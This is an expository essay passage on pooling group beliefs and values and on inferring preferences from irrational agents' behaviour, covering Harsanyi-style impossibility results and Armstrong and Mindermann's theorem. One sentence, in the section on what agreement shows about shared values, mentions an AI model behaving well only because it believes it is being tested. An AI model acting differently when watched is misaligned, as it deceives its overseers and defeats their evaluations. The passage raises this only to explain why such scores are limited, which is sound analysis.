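In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members agree on the probabilities. He proved that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A natural extension would be to average the members' beliefs as well when these differ.

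In the duel, the average of the two men's utilities is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, and 0 if they call off the duel. A group that used these averages would prefer to call it off whatever probability it gave to each man winning, even though both men want to fight. Howard Raiffa noted in 1968 that averaging can overturn a unanimous choice among experts, and according to Gilboa and colleagues, he thought the averages were the better guide.

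Choosing different weights does not solve the problem. Suppose each member has a single probability distribution, and for every member there is some pair of outcomes that only that member cares about. Then a group that maximises expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only if all the members whose utilities it counts have identical beliefs. If no two members have the same beliefs, the group can count only one member's utility, which makes that member a dictator. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) credit the general result to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and to later papers by Mongin, beginning in 1995.

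The proof starts from the same products of probability and utility that make beliefs and values hard to separate in one person. Write P₀ and U₀ for the group's probability and utility, and *w*ᵢ for the weight it gives to member *i*. To respect every unanimous preference, the group's products must be a weighted sum of its members' products:

P₀(*s*) × U₀(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × Pᵢ(*s*) × Uᵢ(*x*) + a term that does not depend on *x*

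Adding this up over all states shows that U₀ is the weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Substituting that back in and subtracting the equation for another outcome, *y*, gives

Σ *w*ᵢ × [P₀(*s*) − Pᵢ(*s*)] × [Uᵢ(*x*) − Uᵢ(*y*)] = 0

Now choose *x* and *y* so that only member *i* cares which occurs. The other members' terms are zero, which leaves *w*ᵢ × [P₀(*s*) − Pᵢ(*s*)] = 0. So either the group gives member *i*'s utilities no weight or it has exactly member *i*'s beliefs. The same argument applies to every member, so everyone with a positive weight must have the same beliefs.

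Suppose one member of a hospital committee cares only about lives and gives an epidemic a probability of 0.8, while another cares only about money and gives it 0.2. If the committee weights the two members equally, lives get a weight of 0.8 and money 0.2 if there is an epidemic, and the reverse if there isn't. No single set of utilities can reproduce this, because the weight on lives would have to be four times the weight on money in an epidemic and a quarter of it otherwise. The committee could respect all its members' agreements only by letting its utilities depend on whether there is an epidemic. If both members had the same utilities, the committee could keep those utilities and average the two probabilities.

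According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the unrestricted Pareto principle and keeping expected utility for the group. He thinks spurious unanimity is a separate reason to give up the principle, which does not depend on showing that groups should maximise expected utility. He also observes that the proof needs the principle to apply to both genuine and spurious agreements. This suggests looking for a version that covers only genuine ones.

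### Deciding which agreements count

Gilboa and colleagues propose counting a unanimous preference only if the outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The duellists' agreement then doesn't count. Under this restriction, the group can and must average both its members' utilities and their probabilities.

Surprisingly, the restriction determines the group's beliefs even about events on which its members disagree. The proof begins with an event that every member thinks has a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it does not. The group must then be indifferent, so it must also assign the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and his co-authors extend this to all other events and find that the group's probability must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that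 add up to 1.

A shared probability can be misleading. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls among many black ones, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. An observer asks them how likely the total number of white balls drawn is to be even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, the chance that the other person also drew one, while someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even, although their answers average 10%.

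In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. They argue that anyone who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted principle would also know enough to pool the members' private information.

They also object that averaging conflicts with learning from evidence. Doctors A and D have an average probability of 0.35, and a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise this to about 0.68. If the doctors update first, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65. So the group's belief depends on whether it averages before or after the test. Taking the geometric mean of the doctors' odds avoids this, because the mean is 0.5 before the test and 2 after it, an increase by the same factor of 4.

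Pivato and Tchouante's deeper objection is that a group's values are an ethical question and its beliefs a question of evidence, so one principle should not determine both. To determine the values alone, they use events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For instance, two people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will both give a probability close to 1/2 that one of its late decimal digits is even. Unanimity about choices that depend on such events implies that the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but does not constrain the group's beliefs.

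*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) uses a more permissive test, which counts a unanimous preference if some single belief would lead everyone affected to share it, even if nobody holds that belief. This rules out a bet on the price of oil between one person who gives a high price a probability of 2/3 and another who gives it 1/3, because no single belief would make both of them want to bet.

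It allows many ordinary investments. In one example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million but cannot bear the risk of losing the $1 million it needs. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30% provides the money in exchange for half the profit. Both would make the deal at either probability, so their difference in belief is not what makes the deal attractive.

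Others have proposed stricter tests. One requires that each person would still have the same preference if they used anyone else's beliefs. Another applies the Pareto principle only when everyone has the same values over the possible outcomes. The table applies the four conditions to the examples.

| Condition for counting the agreement | Duel | Start-up | Doctors A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the relevant events the same probability | no | no | no |
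| Everyone has the same values over the possible outcomes | no | no | no |
| Some single belief would lead everyone to this choice | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone would make this choice with anyone else's belief | no | yes | no |

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their condition gives less weight to people's actual beliefs than the stricter tests do. Even if everyone thinks an event is unlikely, the belief that justifies their agreement may assign it a high probability. They reply that if each person may be wrong, all of them may be. A practical advantage of their condition is that an observer needs to know only people's utilities to apply it, but this also means it cannot show why people actually agree. Doctors A and D satisfy the condition because a shared probability of 0.5 would lead both to treat, even though they do not share that probability.

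Another response is to respect unanimity only once the uncertainty is gone. The group would form its utilities from its members' values and find its probabilities in some other way. Mongin finds this uninformative because it leaves open how to find the probabilities. He also takes seriously the criticism that uncertainty never entirely goes away. An outcome treated as final usually has uncertain consequences of its own, and people may disagree about those too.

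### Beliefs that are shared but imprecise

People often cannot settle on one probability. Danan and colleagues let a belief be a range of probabilities, and say that someone clearly prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility at every probability in the range. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, while the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission wants to respect every clear preference the two governments share, it must use probabilities that both find plausible, between 40% and 50%. If it respects only those shared preferences that involve no difference in values, it may use any probability from 10% to 60%.

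This makes the impossibility less severe, because the governments' beliefs only have to overlap. But if they don't overlap, the Commission can respect every clear agreement only by ignoring one government's values.

Imprecision also creates a new kind of spurious agreement, which can arise even if everyone has the same range. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study judgements that people decline to make. Their principle is that if no member of a group considers one option at least as good as another, the group should not either.

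In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which has a utility of 0 for both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of Ann's good state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform has an expected utility of 10 for Ann, so she will not say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither will Bob, because the reform has an expected utility of 10 for him at 0.2. Yet the average of their utilities for the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that averaged their values would choose the status quo whatever the probability.

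Ann and Bob have the same range of beliefs but rely on opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura consider groups in which each member cares about some outcomes that leave the others indifferent. They prove that such a group, if it follows their principle, can give weight to several people's values only if those people all have the same single probability distribution. Otherwise the group must take its values from one person, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs.

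They avoid this result by applying the principle only when people have the same values over the relevant outcomes. The group must then keep a wide enough range of beliefs to reflect its members' doubts. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 from the reform in the first state and −70 in the second, but Ann gives the first state a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither would say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a group that adopted only Ann's most optimistic probability, 0.8, would. To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura require that for any choice of one probability from each member's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of the chosen probabilities. Any probability that every member finds plausible therefore stays in the group's range.

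### What agreement shows about two agents' values

Agreement between two agents is evidence of shared values only to the extent that the observer knows they share beliefs. Suppose the observer knows that Doctor A's stake ratio is 2 and wants to find out whether a colleague's is 2 or 8. Both doctors see a patient from the 20% register, and neither treats. If the colleague accepts the 20%, the colleague's ratio must be 2, because a doctor with a ratio of 8 would have treated. But the colleague may have reason to think this patient has only a 5% chance of being ill. The colleague's product would then be about 0.1 with a ratio of 2 and 0.4 with a ratio of 8, so the colleague wouldn't treat in either case.

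Let *r* be the observer's probability that the colleague accepts the 20%, regardless of the colleague's values. The doctors are certain to agree if the colleague's ratio is 2, and will agree with probability 1 − *r* if it is 8, so the likelihood ratio in favour of shared values is 1/(1 − *r*). This is 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 2 if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 0, it is 1, and the agreement is no evidence of shared values. The same limit applies to scores that count how often an AI system's choices match people's, since a model might behave well only because it believes it is being tested.

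Even when the observer is sure that the doctors share a belief, one matching choice only narrows the range of values they could hold. If both doctors put the probability at 20% and leave the patient untreated, their choice shows only that neither stake ratio is above 4. Doctor C, whose ratio is 0.5, would also have left the patient untreated at that probability.

In Mongin's second version of the bridge example, nobody is uncertain about anything. Everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The cynics welcome the end of the old ways but would rather the poor did not become better off, because they might then demand more political influence. The sentimentalists want the poor to have the convenience but regret the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the effect it dislikes, so both support the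 bridge. If a different bridge could bring the convenience without ending the traditions, the sentimentalists would still want it, but the cynics would not.

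## When the agent may also be irrational

So far, every agent has chosen the option with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs. People often don't, because they forget things, misjudge odds or act out of habit. An odd choice may therefore reflect a mistake, unusual beliefs or unusual values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour rules out no values unless the observer assumes something about how rational the agent is. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

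The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally, with or without some random noise. But human errors are often systematic, so a program that treats them as random noise will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The observer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further.

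Another doctor, Doctor E, has the same utilities as Doctor A and usually estimates the probability of illness correctly, but overestimates it just after missing a diagnosis.

| Situation | Patients who are ill | Doctor E's estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary day | 50% | 0.5 | treats |
| 2. Ordinary day | 20% | 0.2 | does not treat |
| 3. Just after a missed diagnosis | 20% | 0.5 | treats |

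By Doctor E's own values, treating in situation 3 is a mistake, because at the true rate of illness treatment has an expected utility of 7.6 and no treatment has 8.4. If we take the expected utilities as the rewards, Doctor E's planner picks the action with the higher reward in situations 1 and 2, but in situation 3 it picks whatever would be best in situation 1.

### Every reward function fits every policy

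The first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Knowing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To find how probable a policy is given a reward function, the observer must average over planners:

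P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

The observer has to supply P(*p*), the probability of each planner, before the behaviour can count as evidence about the reward function.

A machine that wants to help the agent might look for a policy that is safe whatever the agent's reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this can go. The *regret* of a policy is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. For any policy π that the machine follows,

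max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

To see why, we can take the reward function *R* for which the best and worst policies differ most in value, and call the difference *M*. The machine's regret under *R* is how far its policy falls below the best one. Under −*R*, the worst policy becomes the best, so its regret is how far its policy is above the worst one under *R*. The two regrets add up to *M*, so at least one of them is *M*/2 or more.

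Suppose treating a patient is worth 1 and not treating is worth −1, or the reverse, and the machine cannot tell which. If it treats, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less. This bound applies to the worst case, so a machine with good reason to think one of the reward functions unlikely can expect to do better.

### Degenerate pairs

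Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy but explain nothing about it. They call these pairs degenerate.

- The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward function is. They pair it with a reward of zero for everything.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with a reward function *R*π, which gives 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else.
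- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. They pair it with −*R*π.

They also show how to reverse any compatible pair. The planner −*p* changes the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. So if (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, (−*p*, −*R*) does too.

The table applies these pairs to Doctor E. Each cell gives the reward for treating, then the reward for not treating. The last column shows what an error-free machine would do in the three situations if it maximised that reward function on the doctor's behalf.

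| Planner | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Machine's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: mistakes situation 3 for 1 | 7, 6 | 7.6, 8.4 | 7.6, 8.4 | treats only in 1 |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | treats in 1 and 3 |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | treats only in 2 |
| Sensible, reversed | −7, −6 | −7.6, −8.4 | −7.6, −8.4 | treats in 2 and 3 |

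All five pairs predict Doctor E's choices perfectly, but only the sensible one leads the machine to the right choice in all three situations. With the greedy pair, the machine copies the doctor's mistake in situation 3. With the anti-greedy pair, it avoids that mistake but chooses wrongly in the other two. With the reversed pair, it withholds treatment from the patients most likely to be ill and treats the others.

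### False belief as one kind of error

Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited planning among the limitations a planner can have. A planner with a false belief chooses the best action for a world that differs from the real one. Such planners are a much narrower class than the theorem allows, and assuming that the agent is one of them rules out some reward functions. For example, a doctor who withholds treatment cannot prefer treatment whether or not the patient is ill, because a doctor with that preference would always treat, whatever the doctor believed.

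But the restriction does not always rule out the opposite reward function. Suppose Doctor F's utilities are the negatives of Doctor E's, so Doctor F wants ill patients to go untreated and healthy ones to be treated. Doctor F will treat when they think the probability of illness is below 1/3. If Doctor F thinks the probability is 0.2 wherever Doctor E thinks it is 0.5, and 0.5 wherever Doctor E thinks it is 0.2, both doctors treat in situations 1 and 3 and withhold treatment in situation 2, and each chooses the best action given their own beliefs and values.

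Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a player holding the other two tens could beat her. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to attract Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

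Doctor E's mistake in situation 3 could also have more than one explanation. The true odds of illness are 0.25 and Doctor E's usual stake ratio is 2, which gives a product of 0.5, too low for treatment. The doctor may have overestimated the odds. The missed diagnosis may instead have made the doctor care more about untreated illness, raising the stake ratio above 4. Or the doctor may have the right odds and the usual values, and treat out of habit. An observer who attributes every apparent error to false belief rules out the last two explanations by assumption.

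### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A simplicity prior halves a pair's weight for each extra bit in that program.

To show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, they first point out that applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function yields the policy. A short addition therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short addition also turns a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate pair. For example, it can make the planner ignore the reward function, or make the reward function give 1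 for each action that matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair has about the same complexity as the original.

The length of these additions depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one never adds more than *c* to its complexity. The proofs then take only a few lines, and the substantive claim is that ordinary languages meet the definition for a small *c*. This is plausible because picking the best action takes little more code than a loop and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the choice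 of how small *c* should be to intuition, and there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair almost as simple as before, because its planner only has to run the policy. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent one for morning patients with the greedy one for afternoon patients could still satisfy the requirement.

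### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the sensible pair is far from it. If the sensible pair were the simplest, a simplicity prior would give it more weight than any single alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and they give three arguments for this.

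They argue first that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the strength of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, they argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so the policy does not seem to determine them. Finally, people have tried for centuries, without success, to find a simple rule for separating someone's goals from their mistakes.

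Critics have replied that these arguments show at most that the sensible pair is complex. It could still be the simplest way to produce the policy, since human behaviour is itself complex. If Doctor E's brain really does combine a set of values with an error-prone way of pursuing them, the shortest program for Doctor E's policy might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then have to include the sensible pair in their description of the policy, plus a little more.

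The argument for the conjecture is that a program for the sensible pair gives the size of the doctor's errors in every situation as well as the policy, so it must be longer than a program for the policy alone unless there is a simple way to work out the errors from the policy. Nobody has found such a way, but the critics hypothesise that the shortest program for the policy already contains this information. The conjecture therefore depends on an unresolved question about how brains produce behaviour.

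Another objection is that the argument, if sound, would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and someone could construct degenerate pairs of the two from a complete record of events. If Occam's razor still works in physics, perhaps it works here too. One answer is that a physicist who could predict everything would have nothing left to do, while a machine that predicts Doctor E perfectly must still decide how to help. But physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need to separate the laws from the starting conditions.

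The physics comparison is a reasonable challenge to the conjecture, but less convincing against the reversed pair. Adding two minus signs that cancel everywhere to a theory of physics changes none of its predictions, including those about other conditions. But a machine given the negative of a reward function would pursue the opposite goal. If the minus signs add 5 bits, a simplicity prior favours the sensible pair by 32 to 1, and no observation of Doctor E's behaviour can change that ratio. The 5 bits depend on how minus signs are encoded in the programming language, not on anything about the doctor.

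### Whether agents have reward functions at all

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay that sets out an earlier version of the argument, describes an agent called H. H keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. H may value the first button, in which case the switch overrides its will, as brain surgery might. It may value the second button, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what H enjoys, in which case H is always rational. Even complete knowledge of H's program is not enough to choose between these descriptions.

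Some commenters responded that H has no values, and that asking for its reward function is like asking for a retractable pen's. The essay's author answered that many human values are like H's, because they change for reasons people may not consider relevant to what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to the framework on other grounds. It questions whether reward functions can represent human preferences at all, since people have limited capacity to think, hold values they cannot measure on one scale, and form some preferences only when asked.

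If these critics are right, some agents have no true reward function, so for those agents the theorem does not describe a hidden fact that observers fail to find. But the practical difficulty remains, because many reward functions fit Doctor E's behaviour, and a program that reports one of them must have chosen it on some other basis.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or as a plausible goal, which observation cannot supply. The essay *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. If Doctor E later expresses regret about treating the patient in situation 3, this assumption implies that the treatment was a mistake, which contradicts the greedy pair.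 Without the assumption, the statement is just more behaviour, and an observer can make the greedy pair fit it by adding a reward for saying those words.

People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often make the same ones. Most would agree that a stranger is angry, or that being drunk impairs judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share prior beliefs about human goals and errors that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that, in the poker example, watching Alice in other games would reveal whether she wanted money or Bob only to an observer who already relied on a narrow, shared model of how people behave.

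In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the machine generalises from them. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels, because it understands what their authors mean by a preference. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste, and more like a preference than like some other biases. The machine would then make large errors wherever people had not provided labels, and greater intelligence would not help, because the problem lies in the categories.

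In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who spends money impulsively may disapprove of doing so, and if the same values and beliefs lie behind both the spending and the disapproval, the difference must come from bias. To apply this method to Doctor E, an observer would ask the doctor on an ordinary day whether to treat the patient in situation 3. A "no" would suggest that the earlier choice was a mistake, but only if the observer assumes that Doctor E's calm judgement reflects the doctor's values better than that choice did. Martin accepts that the method still needs normative assumptions but hopes that it would need fewer.

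### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program can learn an agent's biases while making only a few assumptions. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But a program that allows only for random errors cannot rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

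Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of agent moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 also acted with random noise. A program inferred the rewards from the agents' moves, using a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. The researchers measured how much of the maximum actual reward an optimal agent would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

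In all versions that learned the planner, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. This does not rule out a reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the true rewards in some grids. In another, they assumed that agents were close to optimal and began with a planner trained on optimal behaviour.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
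|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last version was by far the worst at finding the rewards, but when the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started close to optimal. A program could therefore predict behaviour well without having found the right rewards, as one would expect from the theorem.

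Learning the planner also reduced performance when the agent was optimal. The version that knew some rewards reached 86.9% of the maximum, whereas a program with an exact model of the agent's planning reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their agents were simulated and their tasks simple, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people's biases would fit the assumptions.

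### Later formal work

Later researchers have mostly studied how much an observer can learn after assuming a particular model of behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain possible under each of the most common models. They also give exact conditions for how far an agent's real policy can depart from a model before the observer draws false conclusions about the reward function. An observer can use these conditions to check whether a slightly wrong normative assumption does any harm.

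Even a correct model of an agent's errors may not be enough to infer what it values. Standard methods assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, by the same factor for each period of delay. But people may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 on day 30 rather than wait another day, which is inconsistent with exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of agents who discount in other ways does not reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them. In other cases, a known error can help an observer infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a path beside a hole, which a rational person avoids whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer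 where it is.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), shows how much observers have to assume even about rational agents. In a problem with three situations and two actions, a policy provides only 3 independent numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 22 in the agent's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what follows each action. Economists often make up for the missing information by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption rules out false beliefs.

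Other researchers assume they know the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the researchers could infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. The assumed goal is plausible for professional tennis, but an observer studying doctors usually wants to find out their values too.

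### What this means for comparing two agents

If two doctors are rational and only one treats a patient, that doctor must have higher odds or a higher stake ratio. If either doctor may be irrational, this no longer follows, because they could have the same beliefs and values and one could have made a mistake. Identical policies also don't show that two doctors have the same values, since Doctors E and F make the same choice in every situation but want opposite things.

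Assuming that two agents have the same planner makes it possible again to compare their values, but only in part. A planner returns only one policy for each reward function, so two agents with the same planner and different policies must have different reward functions. Agents with the same planner and the same policy may also have different reward functions, because a planner may return the same policy for many reward functions. The assumption also does not show in which direction the agents' values differ. Reversing the shared planner and both reward functions leaves both policies unchanged, but the doctor who cared more about untreated illness becomes the one who cares less.

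The assumption of a shared planner can also be false. Doctors A and E have the same values and choose differently only in situation 3, where Doctor A would leave the patient untreated. An observer who assumed that they shared a planner, and so had the same beliefs and errors, would conclude that they had different values.

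## Learning goals from people whose picture of the world is wrong

An observer who assumes that Doctor B always makes the best choice by Doctor B's own beliefs and values can still get the values wrong by also assuming that the beliefs are correct. Say half of all patients of a certain kind are ill, but Doctor B puts the probability at 0.2. A program records Doctor B's decisions about these patients as the harm of treatment varies, and the records show that Doctor B treats them only when the harm is below half its usual size. The program correctly calculates that the product of odds and stake ratio is 0.5 at the usual level of harm. It then divides by the true odds, which are 1, and gets a stake ratio of 0.5.

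Those are Doctor C's values. The program has mistaken Doctor B's false belief about how common the illness is for a strong wish to avoid needless treatment. If it then advised Doctor B on that basis, it would recommend leaving these patients untreated, which is the wrong choice given Doctor B's actual values.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which the false goal is a place. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly, and compares two short recordings of the robot. In the first, it steps to the left edge, away from the treasure. In the second, it takes two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers the first because they wrongly think that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. A program that models the grid correctly, and treats the person as knowing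 the real layout, infers a large reward for going to the left edge to explain this preference.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A program can avoid this error by treating the person's beliefs as unknown and inferring them along with the preferences. Much of this work starts from the model that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Other researchers had already inferred the preferences of agents with false beliefs. Evans and colleagues added agents who give in to temptation, and studied how false beliefs and temptation interact.

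Their program considers a large family of possible agents. Each has its own utilities, its own probabilities for the state of the world, some amount of random noise, and a rate *k* at which it discounts the future. A reward after a delay *d* counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full utility, so the agent may change its mind when a smaller reward is close. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The program calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each agent and applies Bayes' rule:

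P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

In the test problem, an agent walks through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Alice starts along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whatever she wanted, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop Alice entered.

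If Alice knows the town, the program attributes her route either to a lot of random noise or to naive planning. Naive planning fits only if she prefers the cafe to doughnuts, but not strongly enough to resist them. If she may not know the town, she may have been unaware that the nearer branch was open. Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have headed for a noodle shop on the way, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The higher the probability the program assigns to Beth having thought the noodle shop was open, the more strongly her route suggests that she likes noodles.

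Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the character knew the town and had chosen the cafe before, and then rated four explanations of the route. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had yielded to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In another experiment, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The program and the participants had the same top three explanations for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and particular tastes above temptation.

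In the last experiment, 50 participants saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among participants, 54% judged that the character preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Because that margin includes an even split, the result is only weak evidence that people favour the cafe, but it does show that they do not simply equate what someone chooses most with what they like most. The characters were fictional, so the experiments could test only whether the program's inferences matched people's intuitions. Evans and colleagues named a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

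The program can separate beliefs from preferences only because of the family of agents it considers and the prior probability it gives each one. Doctors A and D make the same choices, so any choice is equally probable for both, and the relative probabilities of the two descriptions never change. The program's output would at least show this uncertainty, unlike that of a program that assumes correct beliefs. But if the real agent is outside the family, the program can assign high probability to a wrong explanation. For example, one explanation that participants rated was that the character just wanted a long walk. In the program, utility comes from restaurants, so it would have to attribute such a detour to temptation, a false belief or noise.

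Later researchers pursued the same aim with other data. Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2018 paper by Reddy and colleagues on inferring what people believe about how their actions work, and Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn the planner. They also cite Gong and Zhang, who found in 2020 that a program can infer the wrong reward from people's ratings of a robot's movements if it ignores the raters' false beliefs.

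### Three ways to score a recording

Marklund and Van Roy ask people to compare recordings of a robot's behaviour instead of watching how the people themselves act. A recording shows what the robot did and where it ended up, so the person does not have to guess either. Their beliefs affect the comparison mainly through what they think would happen after the recording ends.

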